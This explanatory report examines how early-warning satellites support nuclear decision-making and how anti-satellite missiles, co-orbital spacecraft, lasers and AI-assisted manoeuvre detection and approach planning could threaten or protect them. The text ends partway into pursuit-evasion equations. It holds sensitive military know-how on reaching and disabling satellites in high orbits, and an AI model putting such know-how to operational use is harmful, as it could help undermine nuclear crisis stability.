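# AI-enabled anti-satellite weapons and the vulnerability of early-warning satellites

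## What do early-warning satellites do, and why does a nuclear crisis turn on them?

An early-warning satellite carries an infrared sensor that detects the hot exhaust of a missile. The United States and the Soviet Union began deploying these satellites in the 1970s, and the United States, Russia and China operate them today. They are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the US military's term for the sensors, links and people a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use. The satellites come first in that sequence and can alert a government to a missile attack from the far side of the world within minutes of ignition.

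An anti-satellite weapon (ASAT) is any means of disabling, damaging or destroying a satellite. All three of these states have such weapons. Spacecraft that use artificial intelligence to steer themselves could help an attacker reach a warning satellite or help a defender move one out of the way. Armed forces also want to use machine learning in the warning system itself. How much danger this adds depends on what the satellites do for a government and what it would have left without them.

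### Detecting a launch from orbit

A large rocket burns for roughly three to five minutes, and its exhaust plume radiates strongly in the infrared. The warm Earth also emits infrared light, and sunlit clouds reflect it, which makes the plume harder to distinguish. Designers therefore tune the sensors to infrared wavelengths that water vapour in the lower atmosphere absorbs, so little of the light from the ground reaches the satellite. Once a missile has climbed above the moist air, little of its plume's light is absorbed, and the plume appears as a bright moving point against a dim background.

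The Defense Support Program (DSP), the US system that entered service in the 1970s, did this with a telescope that focused light onto an array of detector cells. Early satellites had 2,000 cells and later ones 6,000, according to *Orbital Vigilance* (2022) from the Mitchell Institute, a US air-power think tank. The satellite turned about six times a minute, so the array swept across the Earth about every ten seconds. A few sweeps were enough to show whether a hot point was climbing and accelerating like a rocket or staying put like a forest fire. DSP's successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), carries a scanning sensor for wide areas and another that operators can point at a region of interest. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*, the scanner revisits each area twice as often as DSP and is three times as sensitive.

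Analysts on the ground use the track of the plume to work out the launch point, the number of missiles and a rough heading. Brightness and burn time help them identify the type of missile, and its speed and direction at the end of the burn let them estimate where the payload will come down. Once the engines stop, the signal almost disappears. SBIRS cannot follow warheads as they coast through space, count how many a single missile has released, or tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. If a glide vehicle manoeuvres after its booster burns out, the estimate of where it will land also becomes unreliable.

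Most of these satellites orbit at very high altitudes. In geostationary orbit (GEO), about 36,000 km above the equator, a satellite stays over one point on Earth, and its sensor continuously covers more than a third of the surface. Three DSP satellites could cover nearly the whole globe, but the US Air Force kept more so that two or even three would detect the same launch. Satellites above the equator see the far north poorly because they view it at a slant, and missiles flying between Russia and the United States cross the Arctic. Satellites in highly elliptical orbit (HEO) cover this region better. Their orbit has a low point of perhaps several hundred kilometres and a high point of up to 40,000 km, and a satellite moves so slowly near the high point that it spends hours over high latitudes. Nivedita Raju and Tytti Erästö of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) point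 out in *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) that HEO suited the Soviet Union especially well because its territory reached above the Arctic Circle.

A satellite in low Earth orbit (LEO), up to about 2,000 km, circles the Earth in roughly two hours or less. Its sensor gets a sharper picture than one in a high orbit, but it covers a much smaller area and soon moves on, so a continuous watch from LEO takes dozens of satellites or more. A state can watch the world from high orbits with fewer than ten, so losing two or three matters a great deal.

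### The thirty minutes of an attack

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks, but it can be only a few minutes for missiles launched from submarines or from within a region. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) describes a hypothetical first strike on the United States, which is outlined below with some rough timings added.

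In the first minute or two, the missiles rise out of the dense atmosphere and the infrared sensors detect them. Ground stations process the data and alert the command centres. The Pentagon estimates that China's satellites can detect a missile within about 90 seconds and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The missiles' engines have burned out by about the fifth minute.

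Ground radars then take over, once the warheads are high enough and close enough to be visible over the curve of the Earth. A radar detects the objects themselves, whether hot or cold, so it can confirm that something is really in flight. It also gives a better count and better estimates of where the warheads will land.

Meanwhile, officials confer over secure lines in what Hays describes as an escalating series of conferences. Officers first judge whether the warning data are sound. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, participants in a missile attack conference confirm the details and review the options with the President, the Secretary of Defense and the senior commanders. A final conference oversees the sending of orders. A President who decides to retaliate proves his identity with codes and chooses from prepared options. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the choice into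 a short encrypted message, and the launch crews check that the message is genuine before they act. Land-based missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

Without early-warning satellites, a government relying on radar would have about eight to ten minutes less warning of a missile attack. When US planners designed their first warning satellites around 1960, they expected 20 to 33 minutes' notice of a missile's arrival, against 10 to 25 minutes from the Arctic radars then under construction. If transmitting the order and launching missiles from their silos takes up the last five minutes before impact, a government with satellites has 15 to 28 minutes to assess the attack and decide, while one with only radars has 5 to 20. Losing the satellites therefore removes a little under a third of the decision time on the longest flight and two-thirds on the shortest. The five-minute figure is an assumption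 and radars have improved since, but the Earth's curvature still limits how early they can detect a missile, so the estimate should hold to within a few minutes.

Losing the satellites would reduce warning time and also make an attack harder to confirm. US practice calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, known as dual phenomenology, before anyone treats a warning as credible. An infrared sensor and a radar are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Without the satellites, the radars would still detect an attack over the pole, but no other kind of sensor could confirm it. Some directions also lack radar coverage. Hays notes that the United States closed its southward-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and that in 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth in orbit and could arrive from the south. The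 satellites would have little radar backup against an attack on that path.

### The systems in service

Raju and Erästö found in 2023 that the United States was the only country to disclose details of its early-warning satellites. Figures for other countries' systems are much less certain.

SBIRS has six dedicated satellites in GEO, all active, launched between 2011 and 2022. Two more infrared sensors are active on host satellites in HEO, and another two are in reserve there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Space Force has retired the last two DSP satellites, as Albon (2026) reported on 1 October in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, so the many descriptions that still list a few alongside SBIRS are out of date. The replacements for SBIRS are running late.

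On the ground, the United States has upgraded warning radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland, Fylingdales in England, Cape Cod in Massachusetts and Beale in California. Radars in North Dakota and on Shemya, an island off Alaska, add coverage. The satellites are also used outside nuclear deterrence. In April and October 2024, SBIRS and DSP satellites gave US and Israeli forces warning of Iran's missile strikes.

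Russia's system is called EKS or Kupol ("dome"). Hendrickx's *EKS* explains that these names cover the ground stations and launch vehicles as well as the spacecraft, and that the satellites in HEO are called Tundra. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst, tracks them on his website, Russian strategic nuclear forces. The site's overview, *Early warning*, records six launches since November 2015 toward a planned constellation of ten satellites, including some in GEO. It lists four satellites as possibly operational in January 2026.

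Podvig has revised his count of working Russian early-warning satellites several times. He counted four in January 2024 and three in March 2025, in *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system seems to be down to three satellites* (2025). At the end of December 2025, in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system is not in good shape* (2025), he concluded that Russia might have only one Tundra satellite left, because the others had stopped making the regular orbit corrections that he took as a sign that a satellite was working. Four days later, he backed away from that conclusion in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026).

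Two other satellite watchers, Jonathan McDowell and Scott Tilley, had changed Podvig's mind. McDowell pointed out that the four newest satellites still reached the top of their orbits over much the same longitudes as before. Tilley noticed that all four began to drift west together around September 2025, which looks more like a planned move than four breakdowns, and he was still picking up radio activity consistent with normal operation. Podvig found this fairly convincing but not conclusive, so a careful specialist with public orbital data could not tell whether a nuclear power had one working warning satellite or four.

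With four satellites, Russia could probably watch all the likely launch areas continuously. Podvig thinks reliable detection would take roughly the full constellation of ten. He is not alarmed by the shortfall, because for several years after 2015, when the last of its older satellites had failed, Russia relied on radars alone for early warning.

Those radars are the stronger half of the Russian system. Podvig's overview shows working stations at eleven sites, ten in Russia and one in Belarus, and the big radar of Moscow's missile defence also helps. In *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026), he writes that Ukrainian drones struck one of these sites, Armavir in southern Russia, on 23 May 2024 and seem to have damaged both of its radars. It is not publicly known whether they are back in service. There were also reports of an attack on the radar at Orsk three days later, with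 no clear sign of damage.

China discloses even less. It officially declares its warning satellites to be communications craft, though Raju and Erästö add that they may serve both purposes. The satellites belong to the Tongxun Jishu Shiyan (TJS) series, and those that probably carry infrared sensors are also called Huoyan-1. The Pentagon counted at least three early-warning satellites in 2022. According to the Heritage Foundation, the Pentagon now thinks China probably launched two more into GEO in 2024 and early 2025, which would make at least five. Independent trackers attribute only four launches to the type, and only tentatively. China also has large ground radars that can probably detect missiles thousands of kilometres away. Almost all public figures on how well these systems perform come from the US government, and there are no Chinese statements to check them against.

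### Who would launch on warning?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack and before its warheads land. It appeals mainly to states with missiles in silos. An enemy knows where the silos are, so a government that waits may lose much of the force it would retaliate with. Missiles on submarines at sea are far harder to find, so they create much less pressure to launch quickly. A state that plans to launch on warning needs very good warning, and satellites provide the earliest warning it gets.

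The United States is deliberately vague about when it would launch its nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack. According to Hays, it might launch once it has unambiguous confirmation of a large attack, wait for the first nuclear explosions, or ride out the whole strike and respond afterwards. US war plans contain elements of all three. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first detonations. But Raju and Erästö report that US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, uses the phrase for something very close to launch on warning, differing only in a higher degree of confidence that the attack is real. An official who says that the United States would launch under attack could therefore mean either before or after the first detonations.

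There is some evidence that American planners would rather wait for detonations before launching. The Obama administration's 2013 nuclear guidance told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning, but to keep the ability. General George Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command, told the writer Jonathan Schell in the 1990s that US policy rested on being able to absorb the first wave of an attack. But he added that the people who wrote the operational plans never accepted this policy, and built a process that pushed a President hard towards launching before the first warhead arrived. His account suggests that the procedures for those thirty minutes only weakly reflected the official preference for waiting.

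Raju and Erästö count Russia among the states with a launch-on-warning posture, but note that by 2002 its warning system, including its radars, had decayed so much that its ability to support such a posture was open to doubt. Podvig disputes the history. In the title of a 2019 post, listed in his site's *Blog archive*, he asks whether Russia has a launch-on-warning posture and answers that the Soviet Union did not. The disagreement affects how much losing its satellites would matter to Russia. A government that never meant to launch on satellite warning can go without the satellites for longer, and Russia's years without them are consistent with that reading.

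China has traditionally kept its nuclear forces at low readiness, so it had less need of early detection, but that seems to be changing. The Pentagon now says China is developing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which amounts to launch on warning. It estimates that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles that can launch at short notice, very likely to support such a counterstrike. If the Pentagon is right, China is coming to depend on its warning satellites, as the United States and Russia do on theirs, which they have long worried about.

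### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, and at other US command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Someone had fed a training tape with a simulated attack into the live system. Officers called a threat assessment conference, the lowest-level conference Hays describes, but never escalated it to a missile attack conference. They checked directly with the warning sensors, and neither the satellites nor the radars had detected any missiles.

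The following year, a computer chip failed in equipment that passed messages from NORAD to other command posts. On 3 June 1980 it began to put numbers of incoming missiles where there should have been zeros. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. But the counts on the displays kept changing in ways that made no sense, and officers who checked them against the raw data again found no missiles. The fault came back three days later and was easier to recognise. The Defense Department responded to these alarms with guidance that asked for two independent sources that worked on different physical principles.

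The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with Oko, the Soviet Union's first generation of early-warning satellites. They observed the American missile fields at a steep slant, so that a rising plume would show up against black space, beyond the edge of the Earth. This kept most sunlit clouds out of view, but each satellite had to be held very precisely in position. Around the autumn equinox, the sun, a bank of high clouds and one of the satellites lined up so that sunlight glinted off the clouds, and the system misidentified it as rocket exhaust. It reported one launch from the United States and then four more.

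The duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust a system that had only recently entered service. The ground radars detected nothing in the minutes that followed. Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but if Podvig is right that the Soviet Union had no launch-on-warning posture, mistakenly reporting an attack would have led to frightened phone calls and more checking before anyone fired.

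In the two American cases, the fault was in computers and data links, and satellite data helped to expose it. An officer's scepticism and the lack of radar detections exposed the 1983 error, which came from the satellite system itself. Officers on both sides could check the warnings against working sensors that had not produced the error, and they could do so in peacetime, when they had no other reason to think that a war was about to begin.

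### Crisis stability

Strategists use "crisis stability" to mean that neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other will. It can fail even when both governments would much rather have peace. If a government expects to lose most of its weapons, or its leaders, by waiting while the other side strikes, waiting starts to look reckless. The other side knows this and reasons the same way.

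Early-warning satellites make it easier for a government to wait, because if it trusts them, it knows it will have warning of any attack. On ordinary days and in most crises, they show that nobody has launched anything. If the satellites are disabled, the government loses eight to ten minutes of warning and one of its two kinds of sensor. It can no longer rule out a launch that its radars have not yet detected, and it must work out why the satellites stopped working.

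Stein (2026) finds in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that Soviet and Russian planners have treated the destruction of American satellites as part of the opening attack in a nuclear war, and that the Soviet Union developed anti-satellite weapons to threaten the small number of US early-warning satellites. If those satellites failed during a confrontation with Russia, the President would quickly have to consider whether such an attack had begun. It is some comfort that Russia went years without early-warning satellites and avoided disaster, but its old ones had failed gradually, from age, and Moscow knew the cause. No nuclear power has yet faced a sudden, unexplained loss in the middle of a confrontation, which would be a much harder test.

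## How can an early-warning satellite be attacked?

An attacker can hit a satellite with a missile from the ground, send another spacecraft to attack it, or aim a laser or microwave beam at it. This leaves aside jamming, hacking and a nuclear explosion in orbit. Most evidence on these three kinds of weapon comes from LEO, but early-warning satellites are mostly in GEO and HEO, which some of the weapons cannot reach and others take hours to reach.

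No state has ever fired a ground-launched missile at another state's satellite, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, a survey of 13 countries by a US non-profit, finds that armed forces in current wars have used only non-destructive means against satellites. The evidence therefore consists of tests, manoeuvres that outsiders have to interpret, and what governments say about each other.

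### Missiles from the ground

A direct-ascent weapon is a missile launched from Earth that flies to a satellite without first entering orbit. Near the target it releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that homes in with its own sensors and destroys the satellite by hitting it. They collide so fast that the kill vehicle needs no explosive.

Missile-defence interceptors use much the same technology as anti-satellite missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that a satellite is often an easier target than a ballistic missile. It follows a predictable path and releases no decoys, and the attacker can choose when to fire. As a rule of thumb, a missile fired straight up can carry its payload to an altitude of about half its maximum range, so one that flies 2,000 km can reach a satellite at about 1,000 km. Existing interceptors can therefore reach much of low Earth orbit in roughly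 ten minutes.

The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites of their own in tests. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation dated the first US test to 1959 and the first Soviet test to 1963, in a panel published as CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026). China fired its SC-19 missile without a known target in 2005 and past a satellite in 2006. On 11 January 2007 the missile hit an ageing weather satellite at an altitude of 865 km and broke it into 3,536 trackable pieces, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The United States used a missile-defence interceptor to destroy a failed reconnaissance satellite in 2008, leaving about 175 pieces, and India carried out its test in 2019. Russia's Nudol missile destroyed a defunct Soviet satellite in November 2021, leaving about 1,500 pieces.

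The height of the collision largely determines how long the debris lasts. The American and Indian tests took place at around 300 km or lower, where the thin air soon drags most fragments down. Debris from the Chinese test will stay in orbit for decades. The Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from the four countries' tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. The damage from this kind of attack is permanent, and nobody has disputed which state carried out each test.

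Nearly all of today's missile-defence interceptors are too slow to reach geostationary orbit (GEO), and the Federation of American Scientists finds no evidence that any state has an operational missile that can. Satellites in highly elliptical orbit (HEO) are also out of reach for most of each orbit, though they briefly pass at low altitude over the southern hemisphere.

The main evidence that China is working on such a missile is a launch in May 2013. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, gives its peak altitude as 30,000 km. China described the launch as part of its space programme. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Claims China Space Launch Was ASAT Weapon Test*, Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force space and missile officer, concluded that it was probably a test of the rocket for a new anti-satellite weapon derived from a road-mobile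 ballistic missile. The Space Force infers that China may already have a basic ability to attack satellites in higher orbits.

The flight stopped at 30,000 km, 6,000 km short of GEO, but a rocket that can get that high is close to being able to reach GEO. An object thrown straight up needs a speed of about 10.2 km per second to reach 30,000 km and about 10.3 km per second to reach GEO. The launch did not show that a kill vehicle could find and hit a satellite at that distance. The Secure World Foundation (2023) judged that China's missiles against LEO were probably mature and those against higher orbits were probably still experimental. Its 2026 report examines claims of a new Chinese interceptor, but no one has publicly documented a hit above LEO.

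### The five-hour climb to GEO

A spacecraft that climbs from LEO to GEO usually follows half of an ellipse that touches both orbits, because this takes close to the least possible fuel. The trip lasts half the time it would take to go all the way round the ellipse:

t = π√(a³/μ)

Here a is the average of the two orbits' distances from the centre of the Earth, and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity, about 398,600 km³/s². An orbit 400 km up is 6,778 km from the centre and GEO is 42,164 km from it, so a is 24,471 km. The transfer takes about 19,050 seconds, or 5.3 hours. Waiting for the right moment to leave, or tilting the orbit to match the target's, can make it longer.

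A missile fired straight up from the ground with just enough speed to reach GEO would be a little quicker, taking slightly over four hours. Even at 11.2 km per second, enough to escape the Earth, it would take about an hour and 40 minutes.

An intercontinental missile arrives in half an hour, but an anti-satellite weapon launched from the ground takes hours to reach GEO. To blind the other side's satellites there before launching its nuclear missiles, an attacker would have to launch the anti-satellite weapons hours ahead. The satellites would detect the weapons' exhaust, as they would any large rocket's, and radars and telescopes could then follow them. The defender would know that something was on its way but might still misread it, since ordinary satellites also travel to GEO and China gave its 2013 launch a civilian explanation.

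A weapon already in GEO needs no launch or long climb to orbit. From 50 km away, closing at 100 metres per second, it would reach its target in about eight minutes. Getting it into position takes much longer. One degree of longitude in GEO is about 740 km, so a satellite drifting one degree a day could need weeks or months to reach a distant target, and anyone with good telescopes could watch it approach. A surprise attack in GEO therefore depends mostly on what the attacker has placed there in peacetime.

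### Spacecraft that approach other spacecraft

A co-orbital weapon is a spacecraft placed in orbit that can approach another satellite and interfere with it or destroy it. Inspection, repair and refuelling craft make the same kind of approach, called a rendezvous and proximity operation. According to *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026), a co-orbital weapon could fire a projectile, grab the satellite with a robotic arm and tow it away, spray something onto its optics or solar panels, jam it from close by, or ram it.

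The consequences depend on the method of attack. The effects of jamming end when the jammer is switched off. Towing a satellite out of position leaves no debris but prevents it from doing its job. A collision in GEO would leave fragments that atmospheric drag would never remove, in a belt where the attacker probably has its own satellites. Outsiders can generally track an approaching spacecraft but cannot easily tell its purpose.

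Co-orbital weapons have existed since at least the 1970s, when the Soviet Union fired a 23 mm cannon in orbit, the only gun known to have been used in space. The United States accused Russia of firing a projectile from a satellite in 2020, without hitting anything. The US Space Force says that Russia placed probable anti-satellite prototypes in low Earth orbit in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, the last four in orbits that matched those of US national security satellites. In April 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said Russia was now fielding operational weapons of this kind. He did not name the system, but Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026) identifies it as almost certainly Nivelir, a Russian military programme whose satellites have shadowed American spy satellites. Trackers can confirm the shadowing, but the claim that these satellites are ready to attack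 is the judgement of US officials.

At the CSIS panel, Clayton Swope of the Washington think tank suggested one way to tell a threatening satellite from an ordinary neighbour. Satellites in LEO orbit in planes at many different angles, and changing plane takes a lot of fuel, so a satellite that moves into the same plane as another country's was probably sent there on purpose. Swope's example was a group of Russian satellites launched in April 2026, four of which had just lined up with a commercial radar satellite that supplies images to Ukraine.

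This clue doesn't help in GEO, because satellites there all travel in nearly the same plane. Any of them can reach an early-warning satellite by drifting along the belt, which takes little fuel, and a drifting satellite may only be moving to a new position.

The best-known recent manoeuvres took place in low Earth orbit. In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein, then second in command of the Space Force, described Chinese satellites moving around one another as "dogfighting" and said they were practising tactics. *China's SJ-6 Satellites*, published by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, describes a demonstration that lasted nearly ten months and involved mostly three satellites, and at times four. Kari Bingen of CSIS gave a higher count, saying that commercial trackers had watched five satellites less than a kilometre apart, two of which seemed to have come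 within metres of each other.

At the same panel, Samson objected to the word "dogfighting". She said that satellites in these manoeuvres circle each other under the laws of orbital motion rather than chasing one another like fighter aircraft, and that the word implies a warlike purpose outsiders cannot confirm. She added that the American companies that publicise Chinese and Russian manoeuvres say little about American ones. The manoeuvres demonstrated precise control at close range, but none of the accounts describes one satellite trying to escape another, as would probably happen in a real attack.

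### Close approaches in GEO

The clearest demonstration in GEO came in 2022, when China's SJ-21 satellite attached itself to a defunct Chinese navigation satellite and moved it to a disposal orbit above the belt. Removing dead satellites reduces a hazard in GEO, but the same craft could in principle remove a working one. The 2022 target, however, belonged to China and could not move away.

In the second half of 2025, SJ-21 repeatedly docked and undocked with another Chinese satellite, SJ-25. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) says the two satellites probably carried out the first refuelling in GEO, though China has said nothing about it. Samson told the CSIS panel that one manoeuvre in the series used about six years' worth of fuel. Most satellites must ration fuel because running out ends their working life. If China can refuel in orbit, its craft can move more often and more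 quickly, whether they are servicing satellites or following them.

In *New Rhythms in GEO*, Chang and Bingen studied the positions of 109 Chinese satellites in GEO between 2016 and 2025. Bingen told a panel that about 85 per cent of them had stayed put, but the study found nine that were highly active. Some of the nine moved along the GEO belt and stopped for a while beside other satellites, while others drifted past without stopping.

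Russia's Luch satellite spent years parking beside one satellite after another in GEO, perhaps to eavesdrop on them. In June 2025 Russia launched Cosmos 2589 into an unusual high orbit that takes it past many American and allied satellites in GEO. The satellite released an object there and has repeatedly flown close to it. The Space Review's *The successful development of Russia’s counterspace activities in LEO and GEO* describes Cosmos 2589 as having a probable anti-satellite mission.

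The United States does this too. Samson and Brett report that its GSSAP inspection satellites approached three Chinese satellites, TJS-15, TJS-16 and TJS-17. China's probable early-warning satellites belong to the same TJS series, so the Chinese government has reason to share the worry it causes other governments.

*Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet* (Samson, June 2026) concluded that there was no strong public evidence linking Chinese close approaches to confirmed tests of co-orbital weapons. The manoeuvres fitted inspection, servicing and intelligence gathering better, although China could adapt some of the technology for attack. That conclusion is still reasonable for GEO, but events later in 2026 have changed the evidence for LEO.

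### Lasers and microwaves

A laser beam reaches a satellite almost instantly and creates no debris. At low power it dazzles the sensor, which recovers when the beam stops. At higher power it can destroy the detectors, and an even stronger beam could damage the body of the satellite. Microwave weapons disrupt or burn out the satellite's circuits. The owner might at first mistake laser or microwave damage for an ordinary fault, but could probably tell from a dazzled sensor where the light was coming from.

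Russia has deployed the Peresvet laser with five of its strategic missile divisions since 2018. The U.S. Space Force says Peresvet can hide missile movements by blinding satellite sensors, and that Russia may deploy more powerful lasers by 2030. The Space Force also says China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage sensors, and could have systems able to damage a satellite's structure by the mid-to-late 2020s. Ron Lerch, a Space Force intelligence official, has said that China also plans ground-based microwave weapons against satellites in low Earth orbit, according to Defense Daily's *Directed Energy Systems, Stealth Satellites Areas Of Concern In Chinese Roadmap*.

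Distance protects satellites in GEO from all of these attacks. A beam spreads as it travels, and its intensity falls with the square of the distance. GEO is about 72 times as far from the ground as an orbit at 500 km, so the same laser would deliver about one five-thousandth of the intensity there. Moist air gives early-warning sensors some further protection by absorbing much of a ground laser's light at the wavelengths they detect.

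Distance and the atmosphere only partly protect a warning satellite in GEO from ground-based lasers. Dazzling a sensor takes far less power than destroying it, the sensor's telescope concentrates whatever light enters it, and the satellite has to keep facing the Earth. It is hard to tell from public evidence whether any existing ground-based laser could interfere with such a sensor. A laser on a spacecraft would avoid both the distance and the atmosphere, so recent American claims about space-based lasers matter more for early warning than claims about ground-based ones.

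### The disclosures of autumn 2026

Until recently, the United States acknowledged very few anti-satellite weapons. In February, The Washington Times (2026) listed the US arsenal as three electronic jammers, with weapons that could destroy satellites still in development. On 14 September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink disclosed that the country already had weapons in orbit, which he called "on-orbit space control weapons capable of defending the Joint Force" (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). This phrase could describe anything from a jammer to an interceptor, and it does not specify the number of weapons or their orbits.

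On 26 October, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, published the third edition of its unclassified report *Challenges to Security in Space*. The agency says China and Russia are developing "a formidable spectrum of offensive capabilities", as quoted in *DIA's Challenges to Security in Space 2026* (Karabashian, 2026), an article on the website of a satellite company with an interest in the subject. The most significant new claim for early warning is that China could deploy lasers or other directed-energy weapons in orbit by the late 2020s. This is a forecast, and the agency has not announced a test.

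The Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping dismissed the report as a thief crying "stop thief". He told the state-run Global Times that the United States was exaggerating the danger to justify its own build-up (Deng, 2026, *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats*). The American disclosure six weeks earlier gives his charge some support, but it does not show that the DIA is wrong about Chinese weapons.

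The DIA's report used information only up to July, so it does not cover a Chinese test in late October. Reuters revealed the test on 1 December, in a story The Straits Times ran as *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). Four unnamed people told Reuters that China had tested a weapon in LEO, a few hundred kilometres up. One said it belonged to a system that could attack a satellite with a missile or projectile. Two said China had launched it several months earlier, and two said the test had left no dangerous debris. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026), which had two sources of its own, describes the test as China's first of its kind and probably not explosive.

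A Pentagon official confirmed that the department knew of a Chinese "space weapon test", so the evidence no longer comes only from anonymous sources, but the official did not confirm any details about how the weapon works. China's embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the test and would not say whether China has weapons in space. It is still unclear what China tested and whether it released anything. If the sources are right, China has gone beyond the dual-use manoeuvres that Samson described in June, but only in low Earth orbit.

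### What can reach a satellite in GEO today

Whiting said in written testimony to the US Senate that current threats hold American satellites at risk "in all orbital regimes". This claim is reasonable if it includes jamming and close approaches, but the public evidence does not show that an adversary can reliably destroy a satellite in GEO.

The most credible physical threat to an early-warning satellite in the geostationary belt is now another spacecraft already there. China, Russia and the United States have all shown that they can bring a spacecraft close to another country's satellite, and China has shown that it can take hold of a dead satellite and move it. A working early-warning satellite is harder to seize, because it can move and its owner is likely to be watching.

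The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assesses that China probably intends to field missiles that can reach GEO, but gives no public date for them. The 2013 launch makes this assessment believable. If the DIA's forecast is right, orbital directed-energy weapons could appear within a few years, but they would also have to be in high orbit, close to their targets, to threaten early-warning satellites there.

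No state has publicly demonstrated hitting a satellite in GEO or physically disabling another country's working satellite there. Nor has anyone shown an attack on several at once, which would be needed to blind the United States. An attacker would first need weapons near most of the satellites that carry SBIRS sensors, and the presence of so many spacecraft near them would be hard to explain. Russia has perhaps four working early-warning satellites, so an attacker would have fewer to disable. But they are in HEO, where an approaching spacecraft would have to match a steeply tilted, elongated orbit that few other satellites use, so its presence would also be hard to explain.

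## What does AI add to an attack or a defence in orbit?

An attacker using a spacecraft against a warning satellite in GEO has to find and identify the target, predict its movements, plan an approach and close in. Blinding a whole warning system also requires coordinating several spacecraft. Radars, telescopes and orbital mechanics have made much of this possible for decades. Machine learning, in which a program learns rules from examples or practice, improves some of these steps much more than others.

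### Finding and identifying satellites

An early-warning satellite in GEO is easy to find with a good telescope. The US Space Surveillance Network, which is mostly ground radars, tracks about 45,000 satellites and pieces of debris. It updates its data on each orbit one to several times a day, according to *I Can Hear You Coming* (Mehlman and Falco, 2025). The public data leave out sensitive satellites, but a rival state can search for them itself.

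AI therefore adds little to an attacker's search. It is more useful to a defender, who has to notice when one of several hundred satellites in the belt starts to behave oddly. The usual software predicts where a satellite will be if it coasts, compares this with the next observations and reports a manoeuvre when the difference exceeds a threshold. Most systems use a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of a satellite's position and speed and corrects it with each new measurement. If operators set the threshold low, sensor noise causes false alarms, and if they set it high, they miss small manoeuvres. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *AstroMind* that programs trained on examples detect manoeuvres more accurately and with fewer false alarms. But these programs only classify patterns of movement, and the defender also wants to know why the satellite moved.

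Liu and colleagues tested whether large language models could interpret manoeuvres in orbit. They simulated 133 scenarios with sensor noise and gaps in the observations, and added mock intelligence reports that ranged from official statements to social-media rumours and sometimes contradicted each other. The models answered 399 questions: 66 about the purpose of a manoeuvre, 241 about physical quantities such as its size, and 92 about the threat it posed. Qwen3 did best on the questions about purpose, and QwQ on those about threat. GPT-OSS gave the most usable numerical answers, but only for 136 of the 241 questions about physical quantities.

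All three are fairly small models that anyone can download, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. A harder problem is that the researchers knew the right answers because they had built the scenarios. In GEO, an inspecting satellite and an attacking one can follow the same path until the last few minutes, and the data may not distinguish them before then.

### Predicting moves and planning an approach

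Standard software can predict the path of a coasting satellite days ahead because the path follows from the law of gravity. Its operators' next move is uncertain, and tracking programs often treat future engine burns as random noise. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 203 papers, describes newer programs that estimate an opponent's priorities from its movements during an encounter. So far these programs have been tested only against simulated opponents.

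Planning a close approach takes specialists a lot of work, which limits how many an operator can run at once. Takubo (2026) tries to reduce this work in *OrbitTAMP*. A language model turns an operator's instruction into a sequence of standard manoeuvres, and conventional software calculates the trajectory and checks that it is physically possible. A small, nine-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right plan 75 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent when it could revise its plan after a check. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) uses a similar division of labour. It tests AI agents on seven kinds of mission-planning problem, and an independent program checks whether each plan would work. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), the language model designs controllers on the ground and tests them in simulation, but never commands a spacecraft.

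Automation would save little time in a single attack in geostationary orbit, because the approach along the belt can take weeks or months and human planners can keep up. It would matter more to a state that wanted to move dozens of spacecraft with a small staff.

### The pursuit-evasion game

Once two spacecraft are close, each operator has to respond to what the other does. Researchers study this with a pursuit-evasion game, a mathematical model in which one craft tries to reach another that tries to escape. The usual version measures positions from a point that moves along a circular orbit, and each craft obeys these equations:

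ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + u₁

ÿ = −2nẋ + u₂

z̈ = −n²z + u₃

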